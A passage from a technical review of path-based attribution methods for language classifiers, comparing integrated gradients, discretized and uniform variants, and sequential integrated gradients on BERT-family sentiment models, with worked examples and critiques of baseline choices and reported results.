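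Monotonicity also depends on the axes of the embedding space. Rotating these axes, with a matching change to the network, leaves the model's outputs and IG's word scores unchanged, but it can change DIG's scores. In a two-dimensional example, the word is at (1, 0), the baseline at (0, 0) and the anchor at (0.6, 0.3). The anchor's second coordinate is not between the baseline's and the word's, which are both 0, so DIG replaces it with 0. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the word is at about (0.71, 0.71) and the anchor at (0.21, 0.64). Both of the anchor's coordinates are now between the baseline's and the word's, so DIG leaves the anchor unchanged and the path takes a different route.

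### The 2021 results

Sanyal and Ren tested DIG on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa (a version of BERT with a revised training procedure), each classifying film reviews as positive or negative. They used 1,821 sentences from SST2 and random samples of 2,000 reviews each from IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes, with the padding token as the baseline. For every method, they measured how much the prediction depended on the top-scored 20 percent of words. The table gives the log-odds score, which is more negative when masking those words reduces the probability of the predicted class more. It also gives the word-approximation error and the correlation between the two, which Sanyal and Ren calculated from the three methods shown.

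| Dataset | Model | Log-odds: IG | Greedy | MaxCount | Error: IG | Greedy | MaxCount | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST2 | DistilBERT | −0.950 | −1.222 | −1.259 | 0.344 | 0.229 | 0.227 | 1.00 |
| SST2 | RoBERTa | −0.738 | −0.756 | −0.826 | 0.669 | 0.460 | 0.439 | 0.00 |
| SST2 | BERT | −0.670 | −0.879 | −0.777 | 0.302 | 0.249 | 0.173 | 0.42 |
| IMDB | DistilBERT | −0.446 | −0.878 | −0.795 | 0.379 | 0.256 | 0.255 | 0.98 |
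| IMDB | RoBERTa | −0.733 | −0.683 | −0.470 | 0.708 | 0.484 | 0.470 | −0.68 |
| IMDB | BERT | −0.641 | −1.152 | −0.995 | 0.333 | 0.287 | 0.190 | 0.51 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | DistilBERT | −0.424 | −0.501 | −0.467 | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.230 | 0.21 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | RoBERTa | −0.368 | −0.393 | −0.361 | 0.677 | 0.465 | 0.444 | 0.22 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | BERT | −0.789 | −1.056 | −0.874 | 0.305 | 0.251 | 0.178 | 0.23 |

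On log-odds, the better of the two DIG variants beat IG, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP in eight of the nine settings. The exception was RoBERTa on IMDB, where IG won.

DIG led every other method on all three metrics in only four of the eight settings, though Sanyal and Ren write that its lead holds for all the metrics. That count takes the better DIG variant for each metric. On BERT, plain gradient times input had better sufficiency than DIG on all three datasets, and for RoBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes, IG had slightly better comprehensiveness (0.149 against 0.148). The size of DIG's gains also varied a lot. For DistilBERT on IMDB the log-odds score nearly doubled, while for RoBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes it went from −0.368 to −0.393.

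DIG's lead over IG also depends on how many words are masked. For DistilBERT on SST2, Sanyal and Ren found no difference in log-odds when they masked the top 5 percent of words, but a gap appeared as they masked more. So the two methods were about equally good at finding the few most important words and differed on the words ranked below them.

In a separate human evaluation, Sanyal and Ren used 50 sentences of 5 to 25 words from each of two datasets, SST2 (with DistilBERT) and Rotten Tomatoes (with BERT). Annotators saw the model's prediction for each sentence and three versions of the sentence, with words highlighted according to DIG, IG and GradientSHAP. They ranked the versions by how well the highlights justified the prediction. DIG got a significantly better average rank than IG on both datasets. Sanyal and Ren conclude that people find DIG's explanations trustworthy, but the test measured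 how plausible the explanations seemed to people, not how faithful they were to the model.

### Is closeness to real words the reason?

DIG lowered the word-approximation error in every setting and improved the log-odds score in most of them. The evidence that the lower error caused the better scores is weak.

The correlation between the two measures averages 0.32 over the nine settings and ranges from −0.68 to 1.00. Each correlation comes from just three points (IG, Greedy and MaxCount), so even a value of 1.00 is weak evidence. The reported correlation of 0.00 for RoBERTa on SST2 also looks like a mistake. The published scores give 0.72 for that setting, which would raise the average to 0.40, though they reproduce the other eight correlations. Sanyal and Ren call the relationship weak and don't claim that it is causal.

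Comparing the two variants with each other is a more direct test because they differ only in how they choose the anchor. MaxCount has the lower error in all nine settings, but Greedy has the better log-odds score in seven of them. If closeness to real words determined the log-odds scores, MaxCount should have the better ones. For BERT on IMDB, MaxCount's error is a third lower than Greedy's (0.190 against 0.287), but its log-odds score is worse (−0.995 against −1.152).

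An ablation, in which the researchers swapped out part of the method to see what it contributed, points the same way. They replaced the anchor search with a random choice, either from the whole vocabulary or from the word's neighbours, and ran each version five times on DistilBERT:

| Log-odds score | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IG | −0.446 | −0.424 |
| Random anchor from the whole vocabulary | −0.834 | −0.474 |
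| Random anchor from the neighbours | −0.854 | −0.460 |
| Best DIG variant | −0.878 | −0.501 |

Using a random token from anywhere in the vocabulary gives about 90 percent of DIG's improvement over IG on IMDB and about 65 percent on Rotten Tomatoes. Restricting the choice to neighbours helps slightly on IMDB and hurts slightly on Rotten Tomatoes. Sanyal and Ren interpret the success of random anchors as evidence that closeness to the vocabulary improves explanations. That is possible, but monotonizing a random token can move it a long way, and they report no word-approximation error for these versions. The result is equally consistent with the improvement coming from some other property of the bent path, such as its uneven step sizes.

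DIG also removes only part of the error it is meant to remove, from 5 percent of IG's error (Greedy, DistilBERT on Rotten Tomatoes) to 43 percent (MaxCount, BERT on SST2 and IMDB). If gradients away from real words are unreliable, most of DIG's gradients should still be somewhat unreliable.

### More steps make a different path

Increasing the number of steps brings the total of IG's scores closer to the change in output, but with DIG it makes things worse. Sanyal and Ren measured the remaining gap, the completeness error, as a percentage of that change. For DistilBERT on SST2 they found:

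| Steps | IG: completeness error | DIG: completeness error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 8.1% | 2.3% |
| 30 | 3.4% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 1.2% | 9.8% |
| 300 | 0.7% | 11.0% |

Increasing the number of steps, m, changes the path in DIG, whereas with a straight line it only adds points along the same path. Each extra step in DIG moves to another word, so the path gets longer and passes through new points. Changing m also shifts the existing points, because m appears in the monotonize rule. The sum therefore approximates a different integral.

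The "not good" model from the last section, F(a, b) = b − 2ab, illustrates this. The straight line gave "not" −1 and "good" 0, while bringing in "good" first gave them −2 and 1. A path between these two goes from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0.8) and then to (1, 1), so "good" increases faster than "not" at first. With only these three points, the DIG sum works as follows.

- At (0, 0), the gradients are 0 for "not" and 1 for "good". The step is (0.2, 0.8), which contributes 0 and 0.8.
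- At (0.2, 0.8), the gradients are −1.6 and 0.6. The step is (0.8, 0.2), which contributes −1.28 and 0.12.

The scores are −1.28 and 0.92. They add up to −0.36 when they should add up to −1, because two gradients are far too few to represent the whole path.

Adding (0.5, 0.8) as a further stop, as a new anchor word might, would not fix this. It would change the exact scores from −1.6 and 0.6 to −1.54 and 0.54, since the path now takes a different route. The remedy is to add points on the segments that are already there. Sanyal and Ren call this up-sampling. They insert the midpoint between every two consecutive points, and repeat if necessary:

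| Path through (0.2, 0.8) | "not" | "good" | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 points | −1.28 | 0.92 | −0.36 |
| Midpoints added once | −1.44 | 0.76 | −0.68 |
| Midpoints added twice | −1.52 | 0.68 | −0.84 |
| Exact integral | −1.60 | 0.60 | −1.00 |

For DistilBERT on SST2, three rounds of adding midpoints to the path reduced the completeness error from 4.9 to 1.9 percent. The word-approximation error hardly rose (from 0.227 to 0.233), so the midpoints were about as close to real words as the original points.

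But the log-odds score got slightly worse with every round, from −1.259 to −1.181. It was still better than IG's −0.950, so DIG kept most of its advantage. But if DIG's scores were good because they capture the integral along a well-chosen path, computing that integral more accurately should not make them worse. IG shows the same pattern, with a log-odds score of −0.984 at 10 steps and −0.940 at 300. The completeness error and the log-odds score evidently measure different things, so a low value of one doesn't imply a low value of the other.

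The completeness error also depends on the size of the neighbourhood. The error was 21.4 percent with 10 candidate neighbours per word and 4.9 percent with 500, while the log-odds score showed no clear trend. A larger neighbourhood takes longer to search, and software has to find the anchors one after another because each depends on the one before.

### Does the path have to be monotonic?

Sanyal and Ren require monotonicity so that a sum can approximate the integral. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, showed that the approximation doesn't require it. The position on the path, α, has to increase steadily, but the embedding values can go up and down. The sum of gradients times steps still converges to the integral, which is a Riemann–Stieltjes integral.

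Completeness doesn't require monotonicity either, since its proof works for paths of any shape. Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse (2026) rely on this in *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths*, for models that take genetic data as input. Their paths consist of straight segments, and the changes in output along the segments add up to F(x) − F(x′).

What monotonicity does secure, as Lundstrom and colleagues point out, is the part of sensitivity that guarantees a non-zero score to an input that changes the output on its own. A path that doubles back can violate this. In the "not good" model, let the baseline be "good" and the text "not good", so that only "not" differs and the output falls from 1 to −1. The direct path gives "not" the whole change of −2. Now take a path that first removes "good", then adds "not", then puts "good" back:

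- Removing "good" lowers the output from 1 to 0, so "good" gets −1.
- Adding "not" to the empty text changes nothing, so "not" gets 0.
- Putting "good" back lowers the output from 0 to −1, so "good" gets another −1.

The total is −2, as completeness requires, but all of it is attributed to the word that did not change. Niwarthana and colleagues prevent this with a weaker rule than monotonicity. Their rule requires every intermediate point to match the baseline and the input wherever those two are equal.

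For text, the milder rule seems to be enough to preserve sensitivity at the word level. If only one word differs from the baseline and the other words' embeddings stay fixed along the path, completeness attributes the entire change in output to that word, whatever path its embedding takes. Requiring every coordinate of the embedding to change monotonically is a much stronger condition, and individual coordinates mean little because the axes can be rotated arbitrarily.

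The stricter rule also works against DIG's main aim. The anchors are real tokens with a word-approximation error of zero, so all of the error at DIG's points comes from adjusting them to make the path monotonic. Sanyal and Ren note that without the constraint they could step from one real word to the next. Such a path would need up-sampling, which again adds points between words, and it could still inflate scores if it circled, as in the example with laps around a square. Even so, trading closeness to words for monotonicity is a choice that the mathematics doesn't require.

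### UDIG keeps the detours short

DIG's search starts at the word, and nothing in the choice of anchor directs it towards the baseline. The points can bunch up near the word or stray from the line, which leaves a long jump at the end. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, address this with a different path rule, UDIG:

1. Place evenly spaced points on the straight line between the baseline and the word, as in IG.
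2. Around each point, find the nearest tokens in the vocabulary.
3. Choose one as the anchor with Greedy or MaxCount, and monotonize it as in DIG.

Each anchor now has its own place on the line, so the points spread out from the baseline to the word and a poor choice at one point does not affect the next. UDIG then applies the same sum as DIG, with one round of up-sampling. Finally, Sinha Roy and Kundu divide the word scores by their norm. This leaves the ranking of the words unchanged, but the final scores no longer add up to the change in output.

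They also changed the baseline from the padding token to the mask token, which stands in for hidden words that BERT learns to predict during training. They argue that this training makes the mask token equally neutral towards all words. In their tests, the mask token also brought the model's output closer to zero. For inputs of 25 to 100 tokens, the output was between 0.05 and 0.08 with mask tokens and between 0.69 and 1.12 with padding tokens.

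Sinha Roy and Kundu repeated the sentiment tests on two of the three models:

| Dataset | Model | Log-odds: IG | DIG | UDIG | Completeness error: DIG | UDIG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST2 | DistilBERT | −0.950 | −1.229 | −1.653 | 33% | 25% |
| SST2 | BERT | −0.670 | −0.835 | −1.024 | 44% | 26% |
| IMDB | DistilBERT | −0.569 | −0.566 | −0.966 | 30% | 20% |
| IMDB | BERT | −0.598 | −0.739 | −1.082 | 110% | 15% |
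| Rotten Tomatoes | DistilBERT | −0.424 | −0.482 | −0.531 | 35% | 31% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | BERT | −0.935 | −0.912 | −1.073 | 72% | 26% |

UDIG has the best log-odds score in all six settings. Its comprehensiveness is also the best or tied for the best, though IG has slightly better sufficiency on Rotten Tomatoes.

The second task was question answering on SQuAD, where the model has to find the answer in a passage. BERT predicts where the answer starts and where it ends, and each prediction gets its own attribution. On 950 questions, Sinha Roy and Kundu masked the top half of the tokens. For the start of the answer, comprehensiveness was 0.742 for UDIG, 0.732 for IG and 0.724 for DIG, and the order was the same for the end. The differences were small, but DIG also came last on sufficiency for both predictions, so its advantage over IG on film reviews did not carry over.

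The sentiment comparison has a serious confound because UDIG appears to differ from IG in both its path and its baseline. The log-odds figures for IG on SST2 are identical to those that Sanyal and Ren published three years earlier with a padding baseline. The change of baseline alone could account for much of UDIG's lead. Enguehard found in 2023 that IG beats DIG when both use the mask token as the baseline, and his log-odds score for IG with that baseline on DistilBERT and SST2 (−1.96) is better than UDIG's (−1.653).

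The case for UDIG's path is stronger on completeness, where its error is lower than DIG's in every comparison. On question answering, the error is about 19 percent for UDIG and about 38 percent for DIG. But UDIG's errors of 15 to 31 percent are still far above the 5 percent that Sundararajan and colleagues recommended for IG. The DIG figures are also hard to reconcile with earlier ones. For DistilBERT on SST2, Sinha Roy and Kundu report a median DIG error of 33 percent, but don't explain why it differs from the 4.9 percent that Sanyal and Ren reported.

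With 30 steps each, DIG takes twice as long as IG, and UDIG takes six times as long as IG. To compare the methods at equal running time, Sinha Roy and Kundu gave IG 60 steps, DIG 30 and UDIG 10, using BERT on Rotten Tomatoes. UDIG still had the best log-odds score (−1.128, against −0.936 for IG and −0.912 for DIG). It also scored better with 10 steps than with 30, another case in which a finer path did not help.

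Both DIG and UDIG check each word's path separately, although all the words move at once. Niwarthana and colleagues object that points which are each valid can form a combination that never occurs. Partway along the path for "not good", one point might lie near "never" and the other near "bad", but "never bad" means nearly the opposite of the original text. Sanyal and Ren concede that the choice of points should account for the meaning of the altered sentence, and that their search does not strongly enforce this.

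## Sequential integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Even a path that stays close to real words can pass through sentences with a different meaning, because all the words change at once. Enguehard raised this objection in 2023 against both plain IG and DIG. Partway along plain IG's straight line, every word is a blend of itself and the baseline, and together these blends may form a sentence whose meaning is unclear or very different from the original.

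For example, the "not good" model has output F(a, b) = b − 2ab, so at the point (α, α) on the straight line the output is α − 2α². This is positive until α reaches ½. IG therefore spends the first half of the path collecting gradients at inputs that the model scores as mildly positive, although the model's output for "not good" is −1.

Sequential integrated gradients (SIG), Enguehard's alternative, moves one word at a time and leaves the rest of the text in place.

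### One baseline for each word

SIG builds a separate baseline for every word. For word i, the baseline x⁽ⁱ⁾ is the original text with the mask token in place of that word. SIG then runs ordinary IG from x⁽ⁱ⁾ to the text x. The score of the j-th number in the word's embedding is

SIGᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢⱼ − mⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x⁽ⁱ⁾ + α(x − x⁽ⁱ⁾))/∂xᵢⱼ dα

where mⱼ is the j-th number in the mask token's embedding. All other words are identical in x⁽ⁱ⁾ and x, so they don't move as α goes from 0 to 1. Enguehard points out that this resembles the way BERT and its relatives learn, which is by predicting masked words in otherwise complete text.

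To get one score per word, SIG adds the scores over j and divides the sum by the norm ‖SIG‖. If this is the Euclidean length of the list of word scores (the paper doesn't specify), raw scores of −2 and −1 become −0.89 and −0.45. The division doesn't change the ranking of the words, so it doesn't affect tests that use only the ranking. But it removes the units, so the normalised scores don't show whether the words changed the output a little or a lot. Raw scores of 0.02 and 0.01 become 0.89 and 0.45, and so do 0.8 and 0.4.

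The main drawback of SIG is the amount of computation. It needs m gradient computations for every word, while IG needs m for the whole text. With m = 50 steps, a 25-word sentence takes 1,250 computations instead of 50. On one Nvidia T4 graphics card, Enguehard needed about an hour per model for each of the two short-sentence datasets, SST2 and Rotten Tomatoes. For 2,000 of the longer IMDB reviews, BERT and RoBERTa took around five days each, or about three and a half minutes per review. He recommends using fewer steps on long texts.

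### An exact SIG score is a leave-one-out score

SIG satisfies completeness separately for each word. In Enguehard's equation, the scores of one word's embedding numbers add up to the output for the text minus the output for that word's own baseline:

Σⱼ SIGᵢⱼ(x) = F(x) − F(x⁽ⁱ⁾)

The proof is the one given earlier for IG, with only word i moving along the line.

The left-hand side of this equation is SIG's word score before normalisation, and the right-hand side is the leave-one-out score, which is the change in output when the mask token replaces that word. The two scores are therefore equal whenever the integral is exact. The paper doesn't mention this consequence. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) defines the right-hand side as the "occlusion" score of a token for BERT and computes it by running the model on the masked sentence, without gradients.

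SIG's word scores can therefore be computed exactly as F(x) − F(x⁽ⁱ⁾), without the integral. A 25-word sentence requires 26 forward passes, one for the full text and one for each masked version, instead of 1,250 forward and backward passes. This takes less computation than even IG with 50 steps. It is also more accurate, because a finite sum only approximates the integral. The natural way to check that sum is to compare it with F(x) − F(x⁽ⁱ⁾), which is already the exact score.

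The choice of path does not change a word's total score either, because any path that takes word i from the mask token to its real embedding, with the other words fixed, has the same two endpoints. Enguehard implemented a combination of SIG and DIG, in which each word follows a bent path on its own, but left it out of the paper. With exact integrals, this combination would give the same word scores as SIG. The path affects only how a word's score is divided among the dimensions of its embedding, and users normally sum over those dimensions.

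SIG also has the main weakness of leave-one-out, saturation. When either "superb" or "wonderful" alone is enough to keep the output at 1, SIG gives both words zero, whereas IG gives each ½.

SIG scores for tokens that are only part of a word need careful interpretation. In one of Enguehard's examples, the review "this is junk food cinema at its greasiest", the tokenizer splits the last word into pieces. IG ranks the piece "gr" among the most important tokens, while SIG ranks "ea" among them instead. When one piece is masked, the model may still be able to infer the word from the others. Adding up the SIG scores of the pieces therefore doesn't give the effect of the whole word. Measuring that effect requires masking all the pieces at once.

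### Why the scores don't add up across words

For "not good", SIG gives the following scores:

- To score "not", SIG keeps "good" in place. The output goes from 1 for "good" to −1 for "not good", so "not" scores −2.
- To score "good", SIG keeps "not" in place. The output goes from 0 for "not" to −1 for "not good", so "good" scores −1.

The SIG attributions total −3, although the output changes by only −1 from the empty text to "not good". The extra −2 comes from the term −2ab, which disappears when either word is missing. SIG therefore attributes the full −2 to each word, while IG splits it between them.

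| Model, with both words present | IG | SIG | Total of SIG scores | Change in output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Not good": b − 2ab | −1 and 0 | −2 and −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Both words needed: x₁ × x₂ | ½ and ½ | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Either word is enough: min(1, x₁ + x₂) | ½ and ½ | 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 |

SIG scores every word as if it were the last one added to the text. In the earlier table of paths, "not" scored −2 when it came last and "good" scored −1 when it came last. No single path can put both words last, so the SIG scores come from two different paths and need not add up to the total change in the model's output. The Shapley value also uses many orders, but it averages each word's score over all of them, so its scores do add up to that total.

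Enguehard states that SIG's scores, summed over all words, do not equal the output for the text minus the output for a fully masked text. For BERT on SST2, his measure of the gap was 4.93 with 10 steps and 4.82 with 50, so more steps hardly helped. IG's gap fell from 0.304 with 50 steps to 0.055 with 250. Yet the documentation of his software library, time_interpret's *Attribution Methods*, still includes IG's condition for SIG, that the scores should add up to the output for the input minus the output for the baseline. A user who follows it might mistake a large gap for numerical error and pointlessly add steps.

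SIG does better on symmetry than the paper suggests. In a model of two words whose output stays the same when they swap places, SIG gives identical words equal scores. If both words are w, their scores are F(w, w) − F(mask, w) and F(w, w) − F(w, mask), which are equal because swapping the words doesn't change the output. Enguehard incorrectly claims in an appendix that these scores can differ.

Symmetry can still fail for individual numbers in the embeddings of different words. Let the output be (*a* + *c*) × *b*, where *a* and *b* belong to the first word, *c* belongs to the second, and all three go from 0 to 1. Swapping *a* and *c* never changes the output, but they get different scores. The score for *a* is ½ because *b* rises along with it, and the score for *c* is 1 because *b* is already at 1 when *c* rises. This matters little when users only want scores for whole words.

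### SIG against IG and DIG in 2023

Enguehard repeated Sanyal and Ren's tests on the same three models and three film-review datasets, but used the mask token as the baseline instead of the padding token. For DIG he used the Greedy variant. The log-odds scores, where lower is better, were:

| Dataset | Model | IG | DIG | SIG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST2 | DistilBERT | −1.96 | −1.69 | −2.02 |
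| SST2 | RoBERTa | −1.44 | −0.824 | −1.62 |
| SST2 | BERT | −0.981 | −0.777 | −1.19 |
| IMDB | DistilBERT | −1.50 | −0.779 | −1.95 |
| IMDB | RoBERTa | −1.35 | −0.663 | −1.37 |
| IMDB | BERT | −1.58 | −1.06 | −2.12 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | DistilBERT | −0.540 | −0.487 | −0.533 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | RoBERTa | −0.787 | −0.426 | −0.869 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | BERT | −1.19 | −1.05 | −1.52 |

SIG beat DIG in every setting on log-odds, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and it beat IG in 23 of the 27 comparisons. In the other four, IG had slightly better log-odds and comprehensiveness (0.341 against 0.331) for DistilBERT on Rotten Tomatoes, slightly better sufficiency for RoBERTa on the same dataset, and better comprehensiveness for RoBERTa on IMDB (0.441 against 0.404). SIG's leads range from very small to large, and the tables give no margins of error.

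SIG's extra computation does not explain its lead. For BERT on SST2, where sentences average about 25 words, SIG with 10 steps takes as long as IG with 250. At these settings, SIG's log-odds score was −1.14 and IG's was −0.999. Increasing IG's steps from 50 to 250 had improved its score only slightly, from −0.981 to −0.999.

Since SIG's word scores approximate leave-one-out scores, these experiments in effect compare leave-one-out with several gradient methods (gradient times input, DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP). Enguehard did not include a removal method, so the results could not show how close SIG is to leave-one-out. All three metrics also remove words and measure the change in the model's prediction, which may favour a method that does much the same thing. Some researchers judge other methods against leave-one-out. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025), for example,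 reports how strongly attributions correlate with leave-one-out scores. Exact SIG scores would correlate perfectly with leave-one-out scores if both used the same replacement token and the same output.

### Candidates for the baseline

Enguehard's second proposal, to use the mask token instead of the padding token as the baseline, mattered at least as much as SIG. The baseline embedding is meant to represent the absence of a word, and researchers have proposed several candidates.

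**The zero vector.** Sundararajan and colleagues argue for this baseline on the grounds that unimportant words tend to have short embeddings. They also advise checking that the model's output at the baseline is near zero, so that the scores explain the output itself and not just its difference from some other value. This check is not sufficient, they add, because one can construct an unnatural baseline that passes it but distorts the scores. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) found no discernible pattern in IG's scores on a question-answering example and suggests that the zero baseline was the cause.

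Software uses the padding token to fill short texts up to a common length, so it seems a natural choice for a baseline without content. Enguehard objects that its embedding is untrained, so it may happen to lie close to some words and far from others. Sinha Roy and Kundu also reject it, but because they suspect that training does change its embedding. These explanations conflict, but neither gives any reason to expect the padding token to be neutral.

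**The mask token.** Enguehard argues for the mask token as a baseline because it replaces all kinds of words in training and so should favour none of them. He concedes that a trained token seems an odd choice for a baseline that should carry no information. Sinha Roy and Kundu later made the same argument for UDIG.

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) lists the average embedding as an option for the baseline, along with the token for unknown words. The average lies in the middle of the vocabulary, so it doesn't favour any particular word, but it isn't a real token, so the model never encountered it in training.

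The case for the mask token is good but incomplete, because the model learns to treat a mask as a gap to fill rather than as an absence. In "a superb, moving and [mask] film", the context suggests a word of praise, and the model may behave as if one were there. A leave-one-out score computed with a mask therefore measures what a word adds beyond what the model can guess from the rest. This is sometimes what we want to measure, but it makes predictable words look unimportant.

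The mask's output is also less neutral for short texts. Sinha Roy and Kundu found outputs close to zero for inputs of 25 or more masks, but 0.48 for ten masks and 1.36 for one. The single mask was barely more neutral than padding, which gave 1.40. Many film-review sentences are short enough for this to matter. Checking whether the baseline's output is neutral makes no sense for SIG, because its baseline is nearly the whole text and usually produces a strong prediction.

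In practice the baseline is often just a software setting. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025), which uses RoBERTa, lists zero, mask, padding and mean baselines, and warns that attributions are reliable only if the baseline is appropriate. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* runs IG in eight configurations, combining two baselines, two numbers of steps and two kinds of output. In time_interpret, the default baseline for SIG is zero, although the description on the same documentation page mentions a padding token and Enguehard's paper recommends the mask.

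### With the mask token, IG beats DIG

The appendix to Enguehard's paper repeats all the tests with the padding token. This allows a direct comparison of the two baselines, except on log-odds scores, because the log-odds test seems to have changed along with the baseline.

The evidence for this is gradient times input, which uses no baseline. It ranks the words identically in both sets of runs, so its results should be identical too. On Rotten Tomatoes they were:

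| Model | Log-odds: padding runs | Log-odds: mask runs | Comprehensiveness: padding runs | Comprehensiveness: mask runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DistilBERT | −0.152 | −0.257 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| RoBERTa | −0.211 | −0.121 | 0.062 | 0.062 |
| BERT | −0.806 | −0.438 | 0.143 | 0.143 |

Comprehensiveness is the same to three decimals, while the log-odds scores differ by a factor of up to 1.8. The likely reason is that the metrics remove words differently. Sanyal and Ren delete them for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but replace them with padding for log-odds. Enguehard's log-odds test apparently replaced them with whichever token served as the baseline, so the runs with a mask baseline inserted mask tokens. This is an inference from the numbers. The metric functions in time_interpret let the user choose the replacement for all three metrics, so the code doesn't show which one the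 paper used.

Comprehensiveness gives a cleaner comparison. For gradient times input it stays nearly constant between the two sets of runs on the other datasets as well, except for RoBERTa on SST2, where it changes from 0.085 to 0.076 for no stated reason. The results for the three path methods, where higher is better, were:

| Dataset | Model | IG: padding | IG: mask | DIG: padding | DIG: mask | SIG: padding | SIG: mask |
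| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST2 | DistilBERT | 0.251 | 0.445 | 0.310 | 0.384 | 0.466 | 0.473 |
| SST2 | RoBERTa | 0.227 | 0.405 | 0.249 | 0.263 | 0.398 | 0.440 |
| SST2 | BERT | 0.235 | 0.345 | 0.292 | 0.287 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| IMDB | DistilBERT | 0.186 | 0.534 | 0.297 | 0.304 | 0.585 | 0.564 |
| IMDB | RoBERTa | 0.169 | 0.441 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.291 | 0.404 |
| IMDB | BERT | 0.117 | 0.302 | 0.192 | 0.207 | 0.352 | 0.364 |
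| Rotten Tomatoes | DistilBERT | 0.208 | 0.341 | 0.257 | 0.273 | 0.378 | 0.331 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | RoBERTa | 0.151 | 0.354 | 0.153 | 0.223 | 0.318 | 0.361 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | BERT | 0.201 | 0.307 | 0.267 | 0.293 | 0.360 | 0.390 |
| Average | | 0.194 | 0.386 | 0.245 | 0.269 | 0.393 | 0.413 |

DIG beats IG in all nine settings with padding, which broadly agrees with the 2021 results, where DIG won most settings. With the mask token, IG wins all nine. Across all three metrics, DIG wins 25 of 27 comparisons with padding and IG wins 26 of 27 with the mask. The one exception with the mask, sufficiency for BERT on SST2, is close (0.345 for DIG against 0.352 for IG). Each set of runs uses the same test for both methods, so the uncertainty about log-odds doesn't affect these counts.

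The reversal comes almost entirely from IG, whose average comprehensiveness doubles, while DIG's rises by about a tenth. DIG may depend less on the baseline because its search starts at the word, so many of its points may be close to the word whatever the baseline is.

The averages also cast doubt on Enguehard's explanation for SIG's success. IG with the padding token as its baseline averages 0.194. Switching the baseline to the mask token raises this to 0.386, and moving one word at a time while keeping the padding token raises it to 0.393. Doing both gives 0.413, so either change alone achieves about 90% of the combined improvement. Enguehard takes SIG's results as a sign that the changed meaning of the in-between sentences is an important problem. If moving all the words together distorted the scores badly, IG should still do poorly with the mask token, but it comes close to SIG.

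A simpler explanation is that a text consisting only of padding is a poor baseline. SIG avoids this problem because its baseline contains at most one padding token, surrounded by real words. This would also explain why SIG works about equally well with the padding or mask token in most settings. RoBERTa on IMDB is an exception, where SIG's comprehensiveness rises from 0.291 with padding to 0.404 with the mask.

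### Does discreteness matter?

Enguehard writes that the reversal seems to undermine DIG's premise that the discreteness of the vocabulary matters. For these models, the result does weaken that premise considerably, because IG with a mask baseline computes nearly all of its gradients at points away from real tokens, yet does better than DIG, which was designed to stay near them. In 2021, DIG may have been compensating for a poor baseline.

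The comparison doesn't show that discreteness is harmless, because DIG's lower scores could come from its other faults, such as its large completeness error and the long final jump that its search can leave. A better path through real words might still beat the straight line from the same baseline. UDIG is the obvious candidate, but its published comparison with IG appears to change both the path and the baseline. Enguehard's comprehensiveness scores for IG with the mask token as baseline are higher than UDIG's published scores on both models and all three datasets, for example 0.445 against 0.389 for DistilBERT on SST2. This is only suggestive, because the scores come from separate studies that describe the removal of words differently. A fair test would run IG and UDIG from the same baseline on the same texts.

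Exact leave-one-out scores use only inputs made of real tokens, so they don't depend on gradients at points between tokens. The masked sentence may still be unusual for a classifier, because its final training on labelled reviews normally includes no masks.

### Models without a mask token

GPT-style models have no mask token, so Enguehard recommends the padding token, and Sinha Roy and Kundu recommend either padding or the zero vector. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, replaces the user's words with padding tokens, or with the end-of-text token if the model has no padding token, and leaves the surrounding template unchanged. These choices are conventions, and none of the arguments for the mask token apply to them. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, GPT-style models never learned to treat zero or padding embeddings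 as missing information.

The padding results are therefore more relevant for these models. Replacing the mask token with padding halved IG's average comprehensiveness but lowered SIG's by only about 5 percent. This suggests that changing one word at a time is most useful where no good baseline exists. But Enguehard tested only BERT and two closely related models, all on the sentiment of English film reviews. He proposes extending SIG to GPT-2 by scoring each token with the earlier tokens fixed and any later tokens masked, but he reports no results.

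## Integrated gradients on models that generate text

A classifier makes one prediction per text, while a GPT-style model makes one for every token it generates, based on the prompt and its output so far. Each of these predictions is a classification, so IG's formula still applies. But the user has to choose which of many output numbers to explain and how to treat words the model generated.

### Choosing the number

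The simplest choice is the log-probability of one token. The model first computes a raw score zᵥ, called a logit, for every token v in the vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities. For a token a,

log p(a) = z_a − log Σᵥ exp(zᵥ)

The logit z_a alone is a riskier target, because a prompt word can raise all the logits by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

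The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is a sum:

log P(y₁, …, yₙ | prompt) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | prompt, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Integrated gradients is linear, so a prompt word's score for the whole answer is the sum of its scores for the answer's tokens. The sum has more terms for longer answers, so totals for answers of different lengths are not directly comparable.

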